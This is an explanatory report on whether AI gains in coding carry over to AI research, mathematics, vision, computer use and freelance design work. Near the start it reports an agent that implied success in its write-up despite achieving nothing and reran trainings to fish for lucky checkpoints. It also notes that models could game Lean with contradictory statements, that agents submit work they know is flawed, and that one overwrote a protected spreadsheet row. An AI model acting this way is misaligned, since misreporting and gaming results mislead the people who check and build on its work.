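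*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of the whole process. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way of training models that would beat a strong existing method, then compared their results with those of a recent paper the agents hadn't seen. That paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

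Sol's method made training much slower. After an adjustment for this, Sol achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, apparently by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved none of it, though it implied success in its write-up. Both had repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model), but it mentioned the practice only in passing in the write-up.

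Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, still fell short of its result. Epoch concluded that agents have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out. The comparison is hard, however, because the paper was successful enough to publish, and most human researchers with the same 3,000 hours would probably fail to match it too. The misleading write-ups may matter more in practice, since a person has to check every result before building on it.

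### Fields without graders

Even if AI research speeds up, the gains may go mainly to fields where success is easy to measure. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up applies to well-specified tasks, and a benchmark can only include tasks that someone has found a way to score.

AI researchers also need scores to compare training methods. To compare two methods for coding, a laboratory can train a model with each and give both models 1,000 programming problems. By evening it knows that one solved 700 and the other 610. To compare the methods for legal strategy, it would have to pay lawyers to read hundreds of briefs, and the lawyers might disagree. Automated researchers could run the coding comparison every day, but they would still have to wait for the lawyers to finish the legal one. Faster research could therefore widen the gap between AI's skill at coding and its skill at law.

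Supporters of the extrapolation can reasonably reply that some improvements, such as a larger model or a better way of learning from text, help with everything at once, and that a laboratory could set its automated researchers to work on better graders. Newer models are already better than older ones at picking the stronger of two legal answers. But testing a new grader means comparing its judgements with those of experts, which are slow and expensive to collect.

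In some fields, the delay comes from testing what the AI produces. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) examines how science can validate the many ideas AI is expected to generate, and treats this as the new bottleneck. A better model might propose a hundred promising drugs in a day instead of one, but each would still need tests in cells, animals and then patients, and the patient trials would still take years.

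## Mathematics

Once a mathematical proof is in a suitable form, a computer can check it within minutes or hours, whoever or whatever wrote it, whereas medical researchers often have to wait for results from patients. AI has advanced further in mathematics than in any other field except coding, so mathematics provides the best evidence that the automation of coding will spread to all intellectual work.

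### Results up to December 2026

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of its problems, all of which have answers that a program can check. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, predicted 32% by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that models had reached 94% by September.

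Someone already knew the answers to those problems. Since May, AI has also settled questions that nobody had answered, in what Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls the craziest six months in the history of mathematics. These are some of the main results:

| Date in 2026 | Result | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about 80 years old, is false | OpenAI |
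| September | The Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Full or partial answers to 372 open problems | OpenAI |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Anthropic |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI |
| 24 November | The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 | OpenAI |

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

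In OpenAI's October release, the model completely solved only about 6% of the problems it was given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published answers to 372. Of those answers, 63% (about 234) are complete solutions and another 27% settle special cases. But each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper puts very roughly at $100 to $1,000, so a company can afford the 94% failure rate.

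The VP ≠ VNP theorem is about how many steps a calculation needs. For a square table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates both for a table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, and gets a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450. Shortcuts make it possible to calculate the determinant of a 100 × 100 table in under a million steps, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 2^100 steps, a number with 31 digits.

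Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute it in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the table's size, n. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c. That equals n raised to the power c × (log n)^(1/3). Since this power keeps growing with n, the number of steps eventually exceeds n^100 and every other fixed power of n. The bound is still far below 2^n, so the number of steps the permanent actually requires remains unknown.

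### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. A smooth formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the formula gives about 130 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error can never grow much faster than the square root of x, and for a million it has to be below about 550.

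Bernhard Riemann put the hypothesis in different terms in 1859. The size of the error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and he thought it very probable that all of them are on the middle line, at 1/2.

AI models made progress on the Riemann hypothesis in about three months. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a member of staff told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but raised the proven share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release then included a proof that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 away from the line. Until then, nobody had shown that the zeros keep any fixed distance from the edges of the critical strip, the region that contains them. The mathematician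 Tim Santens, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result "complete science fiction".

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his remark that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A professional was involved throughout, so the work was not fully automated. The VP ≠ VNP proof came closer to full automation. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found the result and wrote both the 70-page paper and a formal proof, and that Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation.

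Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof. The Riemann hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, had estimated a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of them by the end of the year.

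### How a program checks a proof

Alpöge published no readable argument. He published 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which people and models can write proofs that a computer checks. A tiny example shows how it works. The claim is that two even numbers add up to an even number:

```
theorem even_sum (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
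  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line introduces four whole numbers and two assumptions, named ha and hb: a is twice k, and b is twice m. The second line is the claim that a + b is twice something. The last line is the proof, which consists of three rewriting steps:

| Step | What is left to prove |
|---|---|
| Start | a + b = 2 × (k + m) |
| Replace a, using ha | 2 × k + b = 2 × (k + m) |
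| Replace b, using hb | 2 × k + 2 × m = 2 × (k + m) |
| Multiply out the bracket | 2 × k + 2 × m = 2 × k + 2 × m |

Both sides now match, so Lean accepts the theorem. "Nat.mul_add" is the rule for multiplying out a bracket, which someone proved earlier and put in the library. If a model had written k × m in the claim by mistake, there would be no sum to multiply out, and Lean would stop at that step with an error.

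Lean turns these short instructions into a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that users only have to trust the kernel, no matter what produced the proof.

This makes Lean a nearly perfect grader for training. It gives the same result every time, confident prose doesn't affect that result, and it accepts any valid argument, however strange. Like a test suite, it can score any number of attempts without a human reader.

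Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. If someone added the assumption that a = 2 × k + 1 to the example, the assumptions would contradict each other, and anything would follow from them, including 1 = 2. A model training on statements that it wrote itself could earn full marks this way. In OpenAI's October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics.

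The kernel could also contain a mistake. Breitner describes a short spike of bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI became good at looking for them. He hasn't seen an agent exploit one without being asked to. He responded to the bugs by writing a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four tests, covering both problems, that the Riemann proof had to pass. First, experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Second, dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Third, two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the library's statement. Finally, several checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, accepted the proof. One of them,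 nanoda, took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities certified the proof a day after its release.

### Agents built for code

Both a model's own skill and the harness around it can carry over from coding to mathematics. The First Proof test began in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians posed problems from proofs they had finished but not published, so that no model could have read the answers. According to Scientific American, the mathematicians think a system that could solve all the problems would be very useful.

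Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried its agents on these problems. In March its co-founder Michael Truell announced on X that they had solved Problem Six after working on their own for four days. According to gu-log's *A Coding AI Just Solved a University Math Problem?* (2026), he said their solution was stronger than the mathematicians' own. Cursor had built the system to write software. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a Cursor harness that co-ordinated thousands of agents for a week while they wrote most of a web browser.

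Such a system would plausibly carry over to mathematics, because a long proof divides into smaller results much as a program divides into files, and some agents can check what others have written for errors. But the evidence is one problem, reported by a company that sells the system. AI systems from various teams solved up to eight of the ten problems at least partly, so the success is probably due mostly to the underlying models.

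Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is better evidence about the harness. In September its agents produced the first complete Lean proof of the theorem with the help of a system called Prove2Me. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had done the same with general tools and a shared database. The model was also newer, so the result can't be credited entirely to the harness, but the agents no longer needed Prove2Me.

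### What mathematics shows about other fields

Some people conclude from this record that AI's gains are spreading from code to intellectual work in general, and others that the gains are spreading only to fields where a program can check the result.

AI's results in mathematics support the broad conclusion because they haven't come just from trying cases quickly. Some conjectures can be disproved by a single counterexample, which a computer can find by brute force. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. But djbinder found that among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The rest needed an argument that covers every case.

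Some of those arguments impressed specialists. Roman Sauer, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The matrix multiplication result contradicted a common belief that the exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of this.

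None of this refutes the narrow conclusion, because a proof that covers every case is as easy to check as a counterexample once the proof is written in Lean. The counterexample figures rule out only the cruder idea that AI cannot solve a problem unless someone can test the answer by calculation.

Mathematics is also unusually self-contained. A model can find everything it needs in the problem and the published literature, whereas a lawyer has to find out what the client really wants. Even so, building a grader can take a lot of work. For each of its FrontierMath open problems, Epoch AI pays mathematicians to write a program that can recognise a correct solution. So far only OpenAI has bought access to these programs.

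Williams thinks it possible that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't reach far beyond mathematics and coding, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. The Riemann proof gives this some support, because Claude did superbly on the version that Lean could check but badly on a later one that only a reader could check. Alpöge tried to produce this later version for people to read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

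Other proofs were easier to follow. The Lean version of the VP ≠ VNP proof has about 73,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the Riemann proof's length. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through the proof of October's result on the zeros. First Proof's referees now score exposition separately from correctness, which should make it clearer whether models are learning to explain proofs as quickly as they learned to produce them.

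On balance, mathematics is strong evidence that the method behind AI coding works wherever there is a good grader, but weak evidence about law or marketing. It is more informative about timing. Tao's guess was off by about 24 years in the field he knows best, so an expert's confidence that a field is decades from automation deserves less weight than it used to.

### What is left for mathematicians

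People thought of every problem in djbinder's count and cared enough to mention it in their papers, so the count can't show whether AI is good at choosing questions. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to asking what will happen to mathematics, because the question makes mathematicians spectators. He wants them to decide what they want to happen, including which mathematics is interesting. They can keep making that choice however good AI becomes, but they won't necessarily choose better than a model would. It may take decades to learn whether a question was good, so it is hard to train a model to ask good questions and equally hard to show that people ask better ones.

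Publishing an open problem has become riskier. Anderson (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that anyone can now try to solve one by pasting a link to it into a model, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. He calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". In his view, mathematicians used to gain their understanding of a subject by spending hours on failed examples and false guesses.

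Tao wants the profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for what he calls digestion, such as explaining and refereeing proofs. He most values the stage at which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. The Riemann hypothesis has only its first proof. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," said Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean.

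In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that AI hasn't really proved the hypothesis, because a proof has to give people insight. This is mostly a dispute about the word "proof". Hundreds of papers and books draw conclusions that depend on the hypothesis, and those conclusions now hold whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

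Their worry about understanding is still serious. In August the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) imagined in *The End of Mathematics* how progress could stall even if AI became far better than people at mathematics, though he stressed that this was not a prediction. His scenario starts with the rapid growth in the number of papers. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expected OpenAI's October results to lead to practical uses only once people understood the ideas in them, unless society is content to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

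According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial part of the research. Some mathematicians still work without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without it. Mathematicians are still reading the draft. If it is correct, it may be the first proof of the hypothesis that people can follow.

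## Vision and the use of graphical software

A model can do mathematics without looking at anything, and it can be excellent at proofs and code but see poorly. Kitchen fitters, architects and film editors make things that have to look right, so a model would have to see well to take over their work.

Seeing involves several skills. Suppose a kitchen fitter asks a model for help with a plan. The model has to recognise that the drawing shows a sink, an oven and an island. It has to read the drawing precisely enough to tell that the gap between the oven and the wall is 40 mm, not 60 mm. If the fitter sends a video of the finished kitchen, the model has to notice that the oven door hits a drawer handle as it opens. To correct the plan, it has to find the oven in the drawing program, select it and drag it 20 mm to the left. Models are much better at recognising the oven than at measuring the gap,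 partly because of how they process images.

### How a picture becomes tokens

A multimodal model accepts images as well as text and processes both as tokens. Software first shrinks the picture if it is too large, then cuts it into small square patches. The model's vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the model processes alongside the words of the question.

Suppose the plan shows a six-metre wall in an image 6,000 pixels wide, at one millimetre per pixel. If the image must be shrunk to 1,536 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 4 mm, and a 3 mm gap beside the oven can vanish. If each patch is 32 pixels wide, 48 patches span the wall and each covers 125 mm. The model can easily tell which patch contains the edge of the oven, but it can only tell where in the patch the edge falls if the encoder's output records that position. Many encoders were trained to match pictures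 to captions, and moving the oven by 40 mm wouldn't change the caption, so this training did little to teach them the difference.

An agent can ask for part of the plan at full size to recover detail lost in shrinking. It would need at least four of these crops to cover the wall, and it has to realise that it needs them.

### Recognition and exact reading

"Multimodal large language models can see but not perceive" (2024) introduced BLINK, a test that turns classic computer vision problems, such as judging which of two points is further away, into multiple-choice questions. People did far better on it than models. Strong models also did poorly on O-Bench, a 2025 test about partly hidden objects. The models in those studies are long out of date, but models still make elementary mistakes on newer tests.

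*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that ordinary people can answer from the picture alone, each of which three people had independently got right. A model passes a question if any of its three attempts is correct. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37.2% and the newer GPT-6 Astra 65.6%, the best score of the eight models. Su and colleagues discarded questions that models found easy, so these scores don't show how often a model misreads an ordinary picture.

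Counting remains the weakest skill, and Astra again scores highest, at 27.5%. One picture contains 106 rings of a particular colour, and Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. A coding agent might do better by writing a program that sorts the pixels by colour and counts the rings, without relying on the model's vision.

*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) blocks that route to measure the model's own sight. The agent can look at an image, zoom in and overlay a grid, but its programs can't open the image. The agent has to write a program that draws the answer, such as the outline of every gland in a microscope picture, and is scored on how closely the drawing matches a correct one it never sees. Over 54 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol tied at 60.2.

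All ten models tested scored 14 to 36 points higher for getting the overall content right than for drawing it exactly. On the gland picture, the three leading models each traced all 11 glands, but their scores ranged from 40 to 65. They also did much worse on real images than on computer-generated ones (40.8 against 73.8 for Argon), although the two sets contain different kinds of task. Most tasks have only one test image and each model tried each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

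An agent could often call a specialised vision program. On images of the retina, one such program scored 97.5, while the best agent scored 18.8. This helps where a suitable program already exists, which is more likely for retinal images than for kitchen plans.

### Scenes and video

People still do much better than models on questions about what a scene implies. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) contains 522 questions about photographs and silent video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why somebody stops running after a bus. The model answers in its own words, and another model grades the answer with a rubric, giving credit only if it meets every item.

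People scored 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. The human score is high partly because reviewers removed every question on which they disagreed, but that doesn't explain why Astra failed nearly half of the remaining questions. When Guo and colleagues withheld the pictures, Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so it wasn't succeeding by guesswork.

Video was harder than still images for 23 of the 25 models, by about seven points on average. Models that can't read video files received still frames taken at regular intervals. Giving Astra 500 frames instead of 10 raised its score on the clips by 18 points, presumably because widely spaced frames can miss the key moment, such as when the oven door meets the handle.

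Guo and colleagues sorted more than 8,500 wrong answers by cause. Misreading something visible accounted for 53%, failing to infer something out of view for 41%, and faulty logic for only 5%. Extra reasoning therefore helped only modestly, and it lowered the score on some kinds of question.

### Unfamiliar games and ordinary desktops

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, according to OpenAI. The test consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. The score reflects how many actions the model needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public took part, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra beat the human baseline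 on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions.

A good part of Astra's 99.9% score came from the harness, which preserved the model's reasoning as well as its notes from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, Astra scored 62.7%.

ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence of the ability to learn unfamiliar rules than of visual ability. The games take place on simple grids of coloured cells, and Astra translated them into its own shorthand, which recorded where objects were and what changes to make, in order. When it could also run code, it wrote programs that read the board, modelled the guards' patrols and searched for a route. This turned a visual problem into a coding problem, much as an agent does when it builds a mug in Blender by script. The same approach would be much harder to apply to a photograph of a cluttered kitchen,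 because the scene is difficult to write down exactly.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the leading test of ordinary computer use, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old-fashioned web portal. It has to read the company's rules, find the right amounts in messy receipts and bank records, respond to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

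As Epoch AI explains, the benchmark has two scores. One is the share of tasks that the agent completes in full. The other is the average share of checkpoints that it passes, with about 27 checkpoints per task. Steel.dev, which collects published results, lists these among others:

| System | Checkpoints passed | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June 2026) | 54.8% | 20.6% |
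| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the figures for Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra cover only the tasks that work offline, and Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for Fable 5.1. The difference between the two columns matters more than the ranking, because a half-correct expense claim, for example, is sent back to the employee. Opus 5 finished 31% of the tasks, and its average of 68% implies that it passed a little over half of the checkpoints on the rest.

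Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that works this fast could be worth using even if a person has to finish many of the tasks.

For the older models that XLANG Lab studied in detail, the time a short task takes a person was a poor predictor of whether agents could do it. Of the tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Closing a pop-up window that moves around the screen takes a person a second, for example, but agents that work from occasional screenshots couldn't do it. Trends in the length of coding tasks, such as the one behind Shumer's timetable, therefore apply only partly to graphical software.

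### Acting, looking and correcting

An agent that edits a plan or fills in a form acts, looks at the result, corrects what is wrong and looks again. In programming, failed tests reveal many mistakes even if the model would have missed them, but in visual work the agent usually has to notice mistakes itself.

An agent that gets better at noticing faults in its drawings will deliver better work even if it draws no better. Suppose that 40% of its drawings contain a fault. The agent checks each one, notices 60% of the faults, and wrongly rejects 20% of the good drawings. It starts again whenever it rejects a drawing and stops when it accepts one. Out of every 100 drawings, it accepts 16 faulty ones and 48 good ones, so one in four of the drawings it delivers is faulty, however often it is willing to start again. If it noticed 95% of the faults, it would accept only two faulty drawings for every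 48 good ones, so one in 25 would be faulty.

Looking at an image more often can also help. One MarrBench task was to mark the defects on a circuit board. Gemini 4 Argon looked at the board 70 times, four of those times with its own drawing laid over the picture, and scored 97.8. Claude Opus 5.5 looked seven times, missed a thin trace and scored 53.7. Each model did the task once, but Guo and colleagues found the same effect on a larger scale. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.8% on their questions when it answered directly and 51.3% inside Claude Code, where it could use tools to inspect the image.

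Tools help models notice details in pictures more than they help them judge depth. Across four combinations of model and harness, tools reduced the number of answers that missed a decisive detail from 154 to 110. The number that treated things overlapping in the picture as if they were next to each other in space only fell from 102 to 101, since enlarging a flat picture doesn't show how far away things are.

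The loop also fails if the screen changes faster than the agent works. Agents in the pop-up task saw the close button correctly, but it had moved by the time they clicked. The agents XLANG Lab studied spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes. They sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway, which better vision alone wouldn't fix.

Using code instead of the graphical interface has its own risks. GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work on OSWorld 2.0 through code, programming interfaces and files. On a purchase-order task, it edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7, which used the graphical interface more, kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one person's approval.

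### Whether better coding improved vision

Skill at coding does not seem to bring skill at vision with it, since the best coding models are often not the best at vision. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, against 52.6% for Claude Opus 5, but it led on the questions about scenes, with 41.6% against 30.5%. Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5, reproduced by CodingFleet, show the same pattern in two other models. Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 69.2% to 58.6% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, but scored 14.5% to GPT-5.5's 36.2% on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial understanding based on floor plans.

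OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol supports the same conclusion. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the score rose only slightly, from 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 74.1% for Astra. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model has to point to a named button or icon in a screenshot of professional software, it rose from 76.9% to 92.7%. On transcribing printed string quartets, which depends on the exact height of each note on the staff, it rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1. Astra's coding did improve, with a large gain on Terminal-Bench. But gains this uneven are hard to explain as one general improvement, and OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments".

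This fits Epoch AI's "contingent" world, in which companies improve each skill by working on it. Coding helped mainly by giving the agent tools. A model that writes code can crop an image, pull frames from a video or count pixels, which probably explains much of Opus 5's gain inside Claude Code.

Simple computer use has lagged behind coding by months, though percentages on different tests are only roughly comparable. Late in 2025, the best models solved about 80% of SWE-bench Verified, while GPT-5.2 completed 47.3% of the short desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.4 reached 75% on OSWorld-Verified in March 2026, just above the human score of 72.4% (Future Humanism, 2026). By August, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86% and the best agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

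The delay is longer for the tasks that visual professions depend on, such as drawing exact outlines or judging depth, and nobody can yet say how long. On the questions about scenes, Astra scored 24 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but still 40 points lower than people. Two more gains of that size would close the gap. But errors about depth hardly fell even when agents had tools, so closing the last part of the gap may require training on something other than flat pictures.

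## Design and visual effects

Designers and visual-effects artists need visual skills that models have been slow to acquire, and they also have to satisfy a client. The Remote Labor Index tests both. The research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it in 2025 from real freelance jobs. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% that Clark reported was in the top score on this index, which has since reached about 41%.

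### How the index works

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a marketplace for remote work, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. With some additions from elsewhere, the final set has 240 projects in 23 fields, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, architecture, game development and audio. Each project consists of a brief, the client's files and the freelancer's finished work. The median job took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few jobs were very large.

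An agent receives the brief and the files and produces the work. Three trained evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's version. Each decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, done at least as well as the freelancer's, and the majority decision counts. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Evaluators forgive a small flaw if the freelancer's version has a similar one, and they stop reviewing a project as soon as they find something that makes the work unusable.

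The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Almost all the work failed in 2025, and two people who each rejected 97% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every AI deliverable that passed and found no wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50 projects.

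The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results, as search-engine marketing does, which makes it easier than freelancing as a whole. But it also leaves out most writing, because AI could already do much of it, which makes it harder. An automation rate of 41% could therefore overstate or understate the share of freelance work that AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that evaluators must be able to judge the work by looking at it or listening to it, so the projects lean heavily towards multimedia. This makes the index a better guide to design than to remote work in general.

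It also has no score for a second freelancer attempting the same briefs. Even a good freelancer would presumably fall short of the original one's work on some of them, so 100% is too high a standard for human parity.

### Scores since October 2025

The published rates correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240:

| System | Reported | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
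| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The figures up to July come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, takes the November figures from Anthropic's comparisons at the launch of Fable 5.2, a model Anthropic has a commercial interest in promoting. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI releases closely, thinks this gain alone shows that the model can do things no earlier one could (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

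Fable 5's score is 16.1% in reports from July and 15.8% on the current leaderboard, probably because the early figure was incomplete. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% fits 35 passes out of 218. If the other 22 projects had all failed, the rate would have been 14.6%, the worst case that the Center gave at the time. The current 15.8% fits 38 passes out of 240, so three of the last 22 projects seem to have passed. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), those 22 were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, so one would expect them to pass at a similar rate.

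Better models account for only part of the rise. In the 2025 tests, agents had an hour by default and used an average of $2.34 of computing per project. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor where needed and more than 30 professional programs. They also worked with a critic, a separate agent that inspects each piece of work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents tend to overrate their own work and that the critic improved the results.

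Extra time alone wasn't enough. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 had a much longer limit and more software than the first agents and still scored only about 4%. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better controlled because both ran in July in the same harness. Fable 5 did almost twice as well, but its spending cap was $150 per project because it costs more to run, while the cap for the others was $50.

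From October 2025 to November 2026, the best score doubled about every three months. That can't continue for long, since two more doublings would take it past 100%. The score also exaggerates how suddenly the work improved, because a project counts only once it is good enough for a client. Suppose evaluators gave each project a mark, clients accepted anything above 80, and a model's marks followed a bell curve, with about two-thirds of them within 15 points of its average. A model averaging 51 would pass about 3% of projects, one averaging 65 would pass 16%, and one averaging 77 would pass 42%. The average rises by a similar amount each time, but the pass rate rises by 13 points and then by 26. Another 12 points on the average would bring the pass rate to 73%, and 12 more to only 92%, so in this example the last projects take longest.

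As a rough estimate from the index, if a client had paid the full $150 cap for every attempt by Fable 5 and could use 15.8% of the results, each usable project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The real cost was lower because most attempts stayed under the cap, and Fable 5.2 succeeds far more often. But the client also has to work out which results are usable, and trained evaluators needed 11 minutes per comparison even with a professional's version beside them.

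### A ring, an advertisement and a bathroom

The Center shows three of the projects from the July tests in detail and says a client would not have accepted Fable 5's version of any of them.

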